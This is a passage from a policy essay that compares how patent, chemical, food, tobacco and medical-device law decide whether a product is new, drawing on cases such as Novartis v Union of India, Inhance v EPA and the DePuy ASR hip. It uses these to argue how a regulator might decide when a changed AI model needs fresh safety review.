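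The dispute also shows why it matters who applies the test first. In *Graham*, the Supreme Court complained of a "notorious difference" between the Patent Office's standards and the courts', and said that waiting for lawsuits would debilitate the patent system. A weak patent can deter competitors until one of them pays to challenge it.

### India's presumption of sameness

India changed the test to deal with the problem. For decades it had granted patents on methods of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves, and its factories supplied cheap copies to much of the world. International trade rules required it to allow drug patents by 2005. Members of Parliament feared that companies would patent small changes to existing drugs to keep competitors out, so the government amended section 3(d) of the Patents Act.

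Under the amended section, a new form of a known substance is not an invention unless it improves the substance's "known efficacy". An explanation treats salts, crystal forms, particle sizes, combinations and other derivatives as the same substance "unless they differ significantly in properties with regard to efficacy". An applicant can therefore rebut this presumption only by showing improved efficacy.

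The test case was about Gleevec, Novartis's drug for a type of leukaemia. Justice Aftab Alam (2013) recounts its history in *Novartis AG versus Union of India & Others*. A 1996 American patent covered the active molecule, imatinib. Novartis turned imatinib into a salt, imatinib mesylate, and then produced the salt in a crystal form called beta. In 1998 it applied for an Indian patent on the beta crystals, which flowed better, were more stable and absorbed less moisture than another crystal form. The patent office refused, finding the crystals neither new nor inventive. An appeal board disagreed on both points in 2009 but still refused the patent, mainly because of section 3(d).

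The Supreme Court of India dismissed Novartis's appeal in April 2013, holding that imatinib mesylate was not new because the 1996 patent already disclosed it. Novartis had taken much the same position in the United States, where it won 586 more days of protection for that patent after telling the authorities that the patent covered imatinib mesylate. But in India it argued that getting from imatinib to the beta crystals had taken two further inventions.

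The judges were willing to assume that the beta crystals were new, and asked whether they met section 3(d). They held that for a medicine, efficacy means therapeutic efficacy, so better flow, stability and storage were irrelevant. Novartis also had a study in rats in which the beta form gave about 30% better bioavailability than plain imatinib, meaning more of the drug reached the blood. The court replied that higher bioavailability does not necessarily make a drug work better, and that Novartis had offered no data showing that it did.

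Novartis had also chosen a convenient baseline. The rat study compared the beta crystals with plain imatinib, two steps back, instead of with the form immediately before them, non-crystalline imatinib mesylate. Imatinib mesylate is a salt, and salts normally dissolve much better than the plain compound, so the change from imatinib to its salt might account for the entire gain. The choice of baseline made a similar difference to how OpenAI described its August model.

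The court stressed that section 3(d) does not exclude every incremental invention. It did not decide whether lower toxicity would count as efficacy, or say how large an improvement has to be. In *Novartis v Union of India and the Person Skilled in the Art*, Thambisetty (2014) reads the decision as part of a deliberate Indian effort to reject trivial drug patents, but also as a missed opportunity to clarify who the skilled person is. Other critics thought the court's view of efficacy was too narrow and feared it would discourage work on better forms of important drugs.

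The wording of section 3(d) seems to have come from drug regulation. An academic told the court that its source was a 2004 European directive on generic medicines. The directive treats a different salt of an approved drug as the same substance unless it differs significantly in "safety and/or efficacy", in which case the manufacturer has to supply more evidence. So the rule originally determined when a changed product needs more evidence, and the Indian version left out safety.

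A regulator who borrowed the rule for AI would have to include safety among the relevant properties again and reverse the burden of proof. The presumption of sameness worked against Novartis, which wanted the patent office to find a difference, but it would help a developer hoping to avoid a review. The AI version should presume that a changed model differs in the abilities that matter until the developer shows otherwise. The other half of section 3(d) needs less change. The regulator would name the relevant properties in advance and disregard changes in the rest.

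### How AI moves the baseline

A change that is not obvious today may be obvious later, because every published advance joins the prior art. The judges in *Graham* remarked that it had become harder to patent an improvement to a familiar device.

AI could increase how far an invention must go beyond existing work to earn a patent. It makes written disclosures easy to produce and helps ordinary practitioners do things that used to require unusual talent. Kahwaji (2025), in *Safeguarding a Human-centric Patent System*, discusses proposals to replace the imagined human with a "machine skilled in the art". If such a machine could produce most inventions on request, very little would remain patentable. Kahwaji objects that patents are a bargain between human inventors and society, and prefers a strict human standard that rewards only significant inventions. Judging inventions against a person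 of ordinary skill who uses the field's ordinary tools seems a natural compromise, though that standard also rises whenever the tools improve.

Evidence of how this works in practice is still limited. *Patenting an AI-Generated Infringement Detector* (Perritt, 2025) describes a patent application that ChatGPT drafted for a program that looks for patent infringement. The examiner did not object to ChatGPT's involvement but rejected the application, partly for obviousness. Perritt concludes that AI drafting makes such rejections more likely. That is plausible, since a language model learns from what others have written, but one application cannot establish it.

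AI also helps examiners search. The European Patent Office has a tool that converts a claim into a long list of numbers and finds earlier documents with similar lists. A 2024 proposal would treat an invention as inventive if it has a technical effect and no earlier document lies within a set distance of it. But similar wording is a poor guide to obviousness. Adams's battery was a surprise, even though its description might differ from that of an older battery by only a few words. The pouring spout helped to make the insecticide sprayer obvious, although they came from different trades. Somebody still has to decide what a skilled person would have done with the documents a search finds.

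The rising baseline is useful in patent law because it prevents people from owning what has become routine, but it would be a defect in safety review. If the test were whether a model went beyond what the field expected, each year's more dangerous models could pass as ordinary progress. A safety reviewer needs to compare a new model with one that someone has examined, even if that model is now far behind the field.

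## How do regulators separate new products from old ones?

A patent examiner compares an invention with everything the public already had. Product regulators often use a much simpler method, either keeping a list of existing products or choosing a date and treating whatever was on sale by then as old. Only new products then need a notice or an approval.

Both baselines are easy to apply, and a company can usually tell in advance whether its product will count as new. But a product generally counts as old if somebody was already selling it, whether or not anybody had checked it. OpenAI's baseline in August was a release that had at least been reviewed.

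### Chemicals on a list

Under the American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a chemical is new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inventory of chemicals in commerce. Anyone who wants to make or import a new chemical must notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand.

Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, the EPA has had to reach one of three findings on each notice: the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, it probably does not, or there is too little evidence to tell. The EPA must prohibit or limit the chemical if it finds an unreasonable risk or too little evidence.

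About 62,000 chemicals went onto the original inventory. To get a chemical listed, a company only had to report that it had been in commerce since the start of 1975, and did not have to show that it was safe. The EPA could still restrict a listed chemical under Section 6 of the Act, but only after weighing the costs and benefits, which proved difficult. A court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban in 1991, and by 2005 the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under the Act. The 2016 amendment also required the agency to start reviewing the rest in order of priority.

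Whether a chemical is new depends largely on what counts as the same chemical. In 2008 the EPA decided that a nanoscale version of a listed substance was not new, because its molecules were the same. Manufacturers could therefore make a familiar substance in a much finer form without it counting as new, even though very small particles can behave differently in the body.

### An old chemical put to a new use

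A list of substances also misses changes in how people use them. Suppose a factory uses a solvent inside sealed equipment, and another company wants to sell it in a spray for cleaning ovens. The solvent is on the inventory, but far more people would breathe it in.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers new uses of chemicals through significant new use rules. The EPA decides which uses count as significant and new by considering how much of the chemical companies expect to make, how the use changes or increases people's exposure, and how companies will handle and dispose of the chemical. A company must notify the agency at least 90 days before beginning such a use. According to EPA's *Filing a Significant New Use Notice (SNUN) under TSCA*, this gives the agency a chance to prohibit or limit the use before it begins. Canada has similar provisions for "significant new activity",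 which the Government of Canada's *United States significant new use rules and Canada significant new activity provisions* compares with the American rules.

Significant new use rules also fix a weakness in the inventory. A new chemical joins the list once a company starts making it, and the next manufacturer has no duty to give notice. If the EPA allows the chemical only under certain conditions, its order binds only the company that submitted the original notice. The agency therefore generally follows such an order with a significant new use rule, so that other companies have to give notice too, according to EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5*. By 2019 the EPA had issued these rules for 591 existing chemicals, out of tens of thousands on the inventory.

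The EPA accepts that it cannot call a use new if companies already engage in it. This leaves the problem of uses that nobody knows about, which reached court in 2024.

Inhance, a Texas company, had treated plastic containers with fluorine since 1983 to stop their contents from leaking. In 2020 the EPA issued a rule on certain PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, some of which may cause cancer. The rule exempted ongoing uses that companies had reported while the agency was drafting it. Inhance reported nothing, because neither it nor the EPA knew that its process created PFAS. The link emerged only after PFAS turned up in an insecticide stored in one of its containers. In December 2023 the EPA ordered Inhance to stop making nine of the chemicals. The company said this would bankrupt it.

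Inhance argued that "new" means recently come into existence, which would exclude its forty-year-old process. The EPA argued that "new" can also mean "not previously known", and that the agency had not known about this use. In *Inhance Technologies, L.L.C. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Fifth Circuit sided with the company and cancelled the orders. The court pointed out that the Act requires notice *before* manufacture, and that the EPA's definition would let the agency avoid the cost-benefit analysis in Section 6 whenever it discovered an old use. It also thought it unfair to punish a company for not reporting what it did not know, under a rule whose list of affected industries omitted the company's industry.

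As a reading of the statute, this is hard to fault. It is also much the same result as in *Schering*, where the body had been producing an unrecognised compound all along. But the hazard was just as serious for having gone unnoticed, and the EPA now had to use the slower procedure to deal with it. The case also changed who has to look for old uses. Before the ruling, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What's New?*, companies bore much of the burden of telling the EPA about them, and now some of that burden has shifted. (The firm represented Inhance.)

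The use rule is still the most promising part of the Act as a model for an AI novelty trigger. It would apply to an unchanged AI system moved into a high-risk area, just as it applies to the solvent. However, the rule covers only uses that somebody has thought to designate, and the regulator also needs a record of existing uses.

### Food and the date of 15 May 1997

The European Union uses a date to separate new foods from old ones. Under its Novel Foods Regulation of 2015, a food is novel if people in the EU did not eat it "to a significant degree" before 15 May 1997, when the first version of the law took effect. The food must also belong to one of ten categories, but these include foods from plants, animals, fungi and algae, so the date usually decides whether a food is novel. Consumption in any present member state counts, even if the country joined after that date. A novel food needs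 authorisation, normally after a safety assessment by the European Food Safety Authority.

The Regulation gives no figure for "significant". Sellers must work out whether a food is novel and consult a national authority if they are unsure. Those who want to avoid authorisation therefore look for invoices, catalogues and import records from before 1997. Such evidence becomes harder to find every year, and a small producer who kept no records may need authorisation where a large one would not.

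Sellers have also argued that a food is not new if its ingredients are familiar. In 2009 the European Court of Justice considered a fermented Japanese product made from dozens of plants and held that a food can be novel even if every ingredient has a history of safe use, because the production process may matter too. Sellers of cannabidiol (CBD), a compound in cannabis, similarly argued that Europeans had eaten hemp for centuries. Since 2019 the European Commission's catalogue of novel foods has listed extracts containing such compounds as novel, because a history of eating hemp seeds is poor evidence about a concentrated extract. In 2022 the European Food Safety Authority paused its assessments of CBD because it had too little information, including on effects on the liver, so the novelty test served its purpose by exposing gaps in the evidence.

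Under the Regulation, as under American chemicals law, novelty depends partly on use. An ingredient that Europeans took only in food supplements before 1997 counts as novel if a company wants to put it in ordinary food. Engineered nanomaterials have their own category, which closes a gap like the one the EPA left open in 2008.

Foods in use before the cutoff date need no authorisation. Chia seeds had to go through the procedure and peanuts did not, although peanuts can kill people who are allergic to them. A reasonable argument for this is that millions of people eating a food for generations is a kind of test, which would probably have revealed any poison that acts quickly. It is a weaker test for harms that take decades or look like ordinary illness. The same reasoning supports the Regulation's simpler procedure for traditional foods with 25 years of safe use in at least one country outside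 the EU.

Commercial AI models rarely stay in use for 25 years, so most will be gone before long use could provide reassurance about their safety.

### Ingredients that companies declare safe

American law on food ingredients also uses a cutoff date, but most of the dispute is over who decides which ingredients are exempt from approval. In 1958 Congress required companies to get FDA approval before using a new food additive. It exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). Experts can base that judgement on scientific evidence or, for substances used in food before 1958, on long experience. The exemption was meant for ingredients such as vinegar and salt.

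A substance that is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) must legally meet the same safety standard as an additive, and the evidence has to be public. But a company can decide for itself that an ingredient qualifies and start selling it without telling anyone. PBS News' *What additives are in your food?* (2026) reports that companies have been able to do this for nearly 70 years.

Since 1998 companies have been able to send the FDA a voluntary notice. In an economic analysis called *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the FDA counted 1,309 notices for human and animal food up to March 2025, and had finished with 1,215 of them:

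| Outcome | Notices |
|---|---|
| FDA had no questions | 961 |
| FDA stopped at the company's request | 231 |
| FDA found the evidence insufficient | 23 |

The middle row matters most for judging how the system works. A company that expects a bad answer can ask the FDA to stop evaluating its notice, and nearly one in five did, though the figures don't show why. Withdrawing a notice doesn't take the ingredient off the market. Ronholm and Hansen (2026), in *A Regulatory Mirage*, an analysis for the campaign group Consumer Reports, note that the FDA itself has complained that substances regularly go on sale after a withdrawal.

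Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have introduced without notifying the FDA. A 2011 study, based partly on interviews with the industry, estimated the number in human food at about 1,000. The FDA now assumes between 1,000 and 3,000 for human and animal food together. Separately, a panel convened by the flavour industry's trade association has judged safe 1,740 flavourings that no FDA regulation authorises as flavours.

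The rate of new declarations is also uncertain. According to *Secret GRAS determinations may outnumber FDA reviews* (2024), by the environmental group EDF, the FDA estimated that it reviewed 64 new chemicals a year and that companies did not report another 18. EDF searched companies' marketing for eight weeks and found 10 chemicals described as GRAS for which nobody had submitted a notice. It suggested that the true number of unreported chemicals might be as high as 130 a year. Ten in eight weeks is about 65 a year, so reaching 130 requires a further assumption, such as that the search missed half of them. Even 65 would be more than three times the FDA's estimate of 18.

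Companies also used old ingredients in new ways. FDA regulations list caffeine as safe in cola drinks, and some brewers then added it to strong alcoholic drinks. In 2010, the FDA warned four of them that this use did not qualify as safe. *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (Henderson, 2026) lists these drinks among the cases the agency now cites as reasons for reform. All of these cases were found after the products were on sale.

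In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to look into ending the practice of companies declaring ingredients safe without notifying the agency. The FDA proposed a rule in August 2026, and HHS, Kennedy's department, is taking comments until December 9. The rule would make notices compulsory, but it would not require approval, and a company could start selling an ingredient before sending its notice. It would at least deal with withdrawals, because a company that asked the FDA to stop evaluating its notice would no longer have met its duty to notify. At an October webinar, officials repeated that the exemption from approval would remain (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*).

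For ingredients already on sale, companies could file a short form with the name, uses and amounts, but no safety data. Ronholm and Hansen fear that companies will rush products onto the market to qualify for it. Henderson's account suggests that they would have limited time to do so, because the short form covers only ingredients sold before the rule takes effect, 60 days after the FDA publishes the final version. However, companies have known about the plan since August. Ronholm and Hansen's complaint about enforcement seems stronger, because if a company never files, its food would stay legal, and the FDA would only treat the failure as one factor in choosing what to examine later.

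It is unclear how much further the FDA could go on its own. Ronholm and Hansen cite a legal analysis that says it can already require review before sale, while the acting commissioner has suggested that this would take an act of Congress, according to Vohnoutka (2026) in *FDA Wants More Information From Food Makers On New Food Chemicals*. Even compulsory notices may end up in court. In *Self-GRAS No More?*, the law firm AGG expects challengers to quote the FDA's reasoning from 2016, when it kept the system voluntary. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would make companies disclose the safety evidence for ingredients already in use. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in August, according to CSPI (2026), a consumer group that supports it.

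The 1958 exemption resembles letting an AI developer decide for itself that a model needs no new review. Some of those decisions would be right, as most GRAS declarations may well be. But if developers do not have to report them, a regulator cannot count them or check a sample. A short notice for every exempted change would take little effort, and the regulator would not have to estimate the number later from advertisements.

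### Tobacco, labels and quantities

When Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009, it defined a tobacco product as new if nobody was selling it in the United States on 15 February 2007, or if a company has modified it since. A new product needs the FDA's authorisation. The easier route is to show "substantial equivalence" (a phrase also used in medical device law) to an older product, called a predicate. The new product must have the same characteristics as its predicate, or different ones that raise no different questions of public health. Otherwise the company must file a full application with evidence about health risks.

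Because the cut-off had already passed, companies could not rush products onto the market to beat it. But Congress allowed them to keep selling products launched by 22 March 2011, as long as they had filed an equivalence report by then. The FDA received more than 3,000 reports under this provision, and the products could stay on sale while it reviewed the reports.

The FDA then had to say what counted as a modification. In its 2011 draft guidance, it said that a change to any part of a product made it new, and that the label and packaging were parts. The final version in 2015 was narrower, but a product still counted as new if its label made it "distinct" from its predecessor, or if there was any change in quantity, such as more cigarettes in a pack. The largest tobacco companies sued.

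In *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that changing a tobacco product's label does not make it a new product, but changing its quantity does. Labels did not count because Congress had defined a tobacco product by its physical characteristics, defined "package" and "label" separately, and given the FDA other powers over labels. The judge wrote that a new quantity "necessarily entails a change in the amount of constituent ingredients and additives". Dye (2016) reported in *Tobacco companies get partial win in FDA labeling fight* that Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, was pleased because labels had been its main concern. Under current FDA guidance, a cigarette with a new name and no other change needs no authorisation.

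Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, objected that a label can change how people use a product. They argued that the court's reasoning would let a company sell unchanged Marlboros in teddy bear packaging, and that children might think them milder (UCSF, 2016). This is a fair point about health, but the court said the FDA should use its separate powers over labels. Those powers require the agency to make a formal regulation first, which takes longer.

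AI developers make both kinds of change. Giving an unchanged model a new name or a friendlier presentation is like changing a label. It could affect how much people trust the model without affecting its results on any test of its abilities. OpenAI's Pro setting, which uses more computing, is more like a change in quantity. Under the tobacco ruling, the renamed model would be exempt and the Pro version would need review, which seems right for a rule about dangerous abilities but wrong for one about how people use a product.

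Some sellers avoided having to show whether a product was new by changing it so that it fell outside the 2009 law. The law covered products "made or derived from tobacco", so in 2021 the e-cigarette brand Puff Bar switched to nicotine made in a laboratory. In 2022, Congress extended the definition to nicotine from any source.

The exemption mainly benefited ordinary cigarettes. When the FDA extended its rules to e-cigarettes in 2016, it had to use the same 2007 date. Hardly any e-cigarettes had been on sale then, so almost every e-cigarette needed authorisation. A cigarette unchanged since 2007 needed none, even though it is probably more dangerous than an e-cigarette for an adult who already smokes.

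## What happened when medical devices could be cleared as equivalent to older ones?

American medical device law also has a cutoff date, 28 May 1976, and lets a company avoid full review by showing that a new product is substantially equivalent to an older one. The rule is now fifty years old, and researchers have traced what happened to tens of thousands of the devices cleared under it.

Until 1976 the FDA had no power to review medical devices before they went on sale. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device launched in 1970, caused serious infections and a few deaths, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Congress responded by sorting devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, normally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective, usually with a clinical trial.

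Congress could not take existing Class III devices away from patients while the FDA reviewed them, so it let them stay on sale. To keep their makers from having a monopoly, it also let competitors sell equivalent devices after a much simpler notice, called a 510(k) after a section of the law. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) describes this as a temporary measure to help the FDA while it classified every device on the market. The 510(k) nevertheless became the main route to market. *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024) reports that in 2022 the FDA cleared more than 3,000 submissions this way and fewer than 200 by the other routes combined.

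### The decision tree

According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), reviewers ask these questions in order:

1. Is there a valid predicate? It can be a device sold before the cutoff date, one that the FDA has moved to a lower risk class, or one that itself came through the 510(k) route.
2. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate?
3. Does it have the same technology, meaning the same materials, design, energy source and other features? If so, it is substantially equivalent and can go on sale.
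4. If the technology differs, does the difference raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?
5. If it does not, do suitable tests show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate? If so, it can go on sale. If the evidence falls short, the manufacturer can submit more.

A device that fails the first, second or fourth question automatically goes into Class III. It then needs full approval, unless its risk is low enough for the De Novo route, in which the FDA judges a new type of device without relying on a predicate.

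The answer to the fourth question depends on what reviewers need to find out, not on how large the difference is. The FDA gives the example of a knee implant whose new coating differs chemically from the predicate's. As with the predicate, reviewers need to know whether the body tolerates the coating and whether it holds the implant in place. The implant therefore stays on the 510(k) route, but it has to be tested for both.

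The agency reached a different result for a surgical tool that it had cleared for destroying heart tissue. The manufacturer wanted to sell the tool as a treatment for an irregular heartbeat. For this treatment, surgeons would have to destroy tissue in a long, maze-like pattern, which carried new risks, and only a clinical study could show whether patients got better. The FDA called this a new intended use and required full approval.

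If an AI rule copied the fourth question, a model that had become much better at hacking would stay on the easier review route, because reviewers would still be asking the same question, whether it could break into a network. Only the tests in the fifth step could keep the model from being cleared.

The FDA rarely refuses a device at the fourth question, and a new intended use accounts for only about 10% of its refusals. Refusals are uncommon overall. From 2003 to 2007, the agency cleared 90% of 13,199 submissions for lower-risk devices, according to a government audit that *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* summarises.

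### How small steps add up

Because a cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, the baseline moves. Suppose the first wire for a pacemaker lasts ten years on average. The law requires each new wire to be as safe and effective as its predicate, but no test can detect every small difference. If the tests cannot distinguish a wire from one that lasts 95% as long, a series of slightly worse wires could all pass:

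| Wire | Average life | Compared with its predicate | Compared with the first wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 years | – | 100% |
| After 1 step | 9.5 years | 95% | 95% |
| After 5 steps | 7.7 years | 95% | 77% |
| After 10 steps | 6.0 years | 95% | 60% |
| After 20 steps | 3.6 years | 95% | 36% |

Nobody has made a mistake at any step. If reviewers also compared each wire with the first one, using the same 5% margin, they would stop the series at the second step. In practice many steps are improvements, so the last device in a chain can also be better than the first, but the rule provides no way to tell whether it is better or worse.

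How soon this matters depends on how long each step takes. The newest predicate that a manufacturer cites is 3.6 years old on average, so ten steps would take about 36 years. OpenAI updated Sol and Luna after four weeks, and at that pace ten steps would take less than ten months. The same problem arises under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one.

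### A test of equivalence, not safety

In October 1982 Medtronic notified the FDA of a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. By the end of November the agency had found it substantially equivalent to leads sold before 1976. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Three years later her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause.

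Lohr sued under Florida law. Medtronic argued that the FDA's finding amounted to a federal requirement on the lead's design, which state law could not contradict. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and allowed Lohr's claim about the design to go ahead. It quoted the appeals court's remark that the 510(k) process "is focused on equivalence, not safety", and noted that nobody had formally reviewed the design of the lead, or of the older leads, for safety under the 1976 law. The FDA's letter had warned Medtronic that describing the clearance as official approval would be misleading.

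The Court also noted that full approval took the FDA an average of 1,200 hours, compared with 20 for a 510(k) review. A House of Representatives report had found that nearly 1,000 of about 1,100 new Class III devices sold since 1976 had been cleared as equivalent to older ones.

Lawyers who defend manufacturers think the Court's description is out of date. Bexis (2017) suggests that, at best, it fitted the process of the 1980s. This view has some merit, since Congress wrote a fuller definition of equivalence into law in 1990, and the FDA maintains that safety underlies every decision under this route. But the agency still relies partly on its earlier finding about the predicate, so weaknesses in that finding can carry over to later devices.

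### The metal-on-metal hip

In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a DePuy artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup, although there had been no clinical study of it. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA documents to trace the hip's predicates, then their predicates, and so on. The resulting tree contained 95 devices and went back more than five decades.

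It traced back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had long ago discontinued all three because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips, according to passages of the article quoted in RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). The hips were still valid predicates because the law excludes a device only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has ruled against it, not if its maker withdraws it voluntarily.

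The ASR XL also combined a surface, a metal-on-metal joint and a large ball that each resembled something in an earlier device. A patent examiner would have called such a hip new because no single earlier device had all three features, but the device reviewers used the earlier devices together to find that it was not new.

The FDA's 2014 guidance limits this practice. A manufacturer can no longer take the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another with a different intended use. It can still combine features from several predicates with the same intended use, but one of them must generally be enough on its own to get the device through the first four questions.

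In September 2008, two months after the ASR XL was cleared in the United States, the Australian registry of joint replacements reported that patients with the hip were needing repeat operations at a high rate. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate at about 13% within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy had withdrawn the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By January 2013 the company faced nearly 10,000 lawsuits, according to RAPS (2013).

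Ardaugh and her co-authors think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the registry data showed it after nine months. This is plausible, although a registry follows many more patients than most trials. In May 2011, after clearing the devices, the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products were performing in patients, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

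Later hip implants have similar ancestries. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* examined 2,118 hip devices from 1976 to 2020 and found that some had as many as 242 descendants. Of 51 devices that the FDA let onto the market in the year to May 2020, 32 had a direct or indirect link to a predicate recalled for a design fault. Such a link does not by itself show that a device is unsafe, because almost any two devices in such a dense network may be connected, and a distant descendant need not share the faulty part.

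### Do recalled predicates lead to recalled devices?

Two studies published in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 looked for a wider pattern, using recalls as a measure of safety. Class I devices are those with the lowest risk, but a Class I recall is the most serious kind, for faults that could well cause severe injury or death.

Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 devices that had been cleared through the 510(k) route and had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 (44%) had at least one predicate that had also had a Class I recall. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because the sample included only recalled devices. The researchers therefore also compared devices that used recalled ones as predicates with matched controls, and found that their risk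 of a later Class I recall was 6.4 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, used a program to extract the predicates from the public documents of 35,176 devices that the FDA had cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, manufacturers had recalled 11.4% of these devices for serious or moderate faults. If a device's predicates had three or more recalls in progress, its chance of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher than that of a device whose predicates had none. That is a large increase, but it applied to fewer than 1% of the devices. Devices with more predicates had slightly more recalls. So did devices whose newest predicate was more recent, perhaps because problems with a recent device have had less time to emerge.

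Neither study proves that the predicate caused the later fault. Some types of device fail more often than others, and a new infusion pump will usually have an older infusion pump as its predicate, so both may fail often because of their type. Matching reduces this problem but does not remove it. A warning sign still helps a regulator decide where to look harder, whether or not it is a cause.

Zhalechian and colleagues tested this idea on more than 31,000 past submissions. They trained a program to predict recalls from what the FDA knew when it received each submission, and found that the number of recalls among a device's predicates, especially recent ones, was a strong predictor. Their proposed system would accept the safest submissions, reject the riskiest and send the uncertain ones to human experts. They estimate from historical data that it would have lowered the recall rate by about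 a third and the FDA's workload by 40%, but manufacturers might choose their predicates differently if they knew how the program worked.

### The argument over whether to replace the route

In July 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, completed a review of the 510(k) route that the FDA had commissioned. It concluded that the route lacked the legal basis to screen moderate-risk devices reliably for safety and effectiveness, and could not be made to do so. The committee advised the FDA to stop trying to repair the process and work on a replacement, as Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011) reports.

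The FDA rejected this within the month. MPR News' *FDA's 'flawed' device pathway persists with industry backing* (2018) reports that the agency later told the Associated Press it can demand "exhaustive testing" under the route when necessary, but that most lower-risk devices do not need trials in patients. A 2012 bill to stop companies from relying on recalled predicates failed in Congress. One of the researchers behind the first *JAMA* study told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing the loophole would still take an act of Congress.

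The FDA responded to the *JAMA* studies by saying that there had been fewer than 150 of the most serious recalls in five years, while more than 120,000 devices had gone through the route (Herper, 2023, *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*). These figures imply a rate of about 0.1%, but the recalls cover only five years, while the clearances must cover about four decades, given roughly 3,000 a year. Following each device over time would give a fairer rate.

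Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, did this for every device that the FDA let onto the market from 2008 to 2017, counting recalls up to the end of 2019:

| | 510(k) route | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |

The rate of serious recalls is several times what the FDA's comparison implies, but still low. If a typical risk is 0.8%, 6.4 times that is about 5%. The table also shows that nearly all devices used this route, which undermines a common argument against it, based on the fact that most serious recalls involve devices that used it.

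Devices that need full approval are more dangerous to begin with, and the FDA watches them more closely afterwards, so the figures are not evidence that full review makes devices less safe. Changes are also counted differently in the two columns. A significant change to a 510(k) device needs a new submission and appears as a new device, while the FDA files changes to a fully approved device under the original approval. A fully approved heart device with dozens of modifications therefore counts as one device, and a fault in any version counts against it.

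A recall need not mean that a product was too dangerous to use, according to Eric Henry of the law firm King & Spalding, quoted in Schmitt (2023, *Expert*). He notes that the term also covers routine corrections, and that a company may have fixed a predicate's fault before anyone copied the device. He suggests worrying only about Class I recalls. But that would exclude the metal-on-metal DePuy ASR hip, the best-known failure of the equivalence route, because the FDA put its recall in Class II, the middle class (*Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, 2011).

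The main argument for the route is speed. A 1986 FDA memo, *Premarket Notification Review Program*, warned that too narrow a view of equivalence would delay devices that benefit the public, while too broad a view would let new risks onto the market. The recall studies measure only the second kind of error and don't count the patients who got a better device sooner, so they cannot show whether the route does more good than harm. They do make a fairly strong case for barring companies from choosing a predicate with a known serious fault, a much smaller reform than the one the Institute of Medicine wanted.

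### AI devices and their updates

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States have come through the 510(k) route, so their records provide some direct evidence of how it handles software that developers could keep changing. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) grouped 567 FDA decisions into 416 separate devices. It counted a decision as an update when the new device and its predicate came from the same company, had the same product code and used AI.

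By July 2023, 101 of the 416 devices had at least one update, but retraining the model on new data was reported for only six. The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new task for the AI. For instance, a program that had detected fractures only in wrists later detected them in ankles, elbows and other parts of the body. Wu and colleagues consider many of these updates to be effectively new devices.

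Six may be too low, because companies reported changes to the models in another 22 devices without explaining them. The method also could not detect updates that companies made without a new submission. Even so, companies went through the process to advertise new functions but rarely to retrain existing models. This is probably partly because of the cost of gathering data and a rule that made a retrained model go through almost the same process as a new product. The FDA had only just begun to let developers agree on changes in advance.

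Wu and colleagues also tested the effects of retraining on software that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, using images from three hospitals. They scored each model on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One model, trained at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, scored 0.645 on X-rays from a Boston hospital. After further training on 5,000 Boston images, it scored 0.883 there, but its score on the original Maryland images fell from 0.835 to 0.691. A reviewer who tested the updated model only on Boston images would have missed this decline. To establish that an updated model is equivalent to its predecessor, someone has to test it everywhere people use it.

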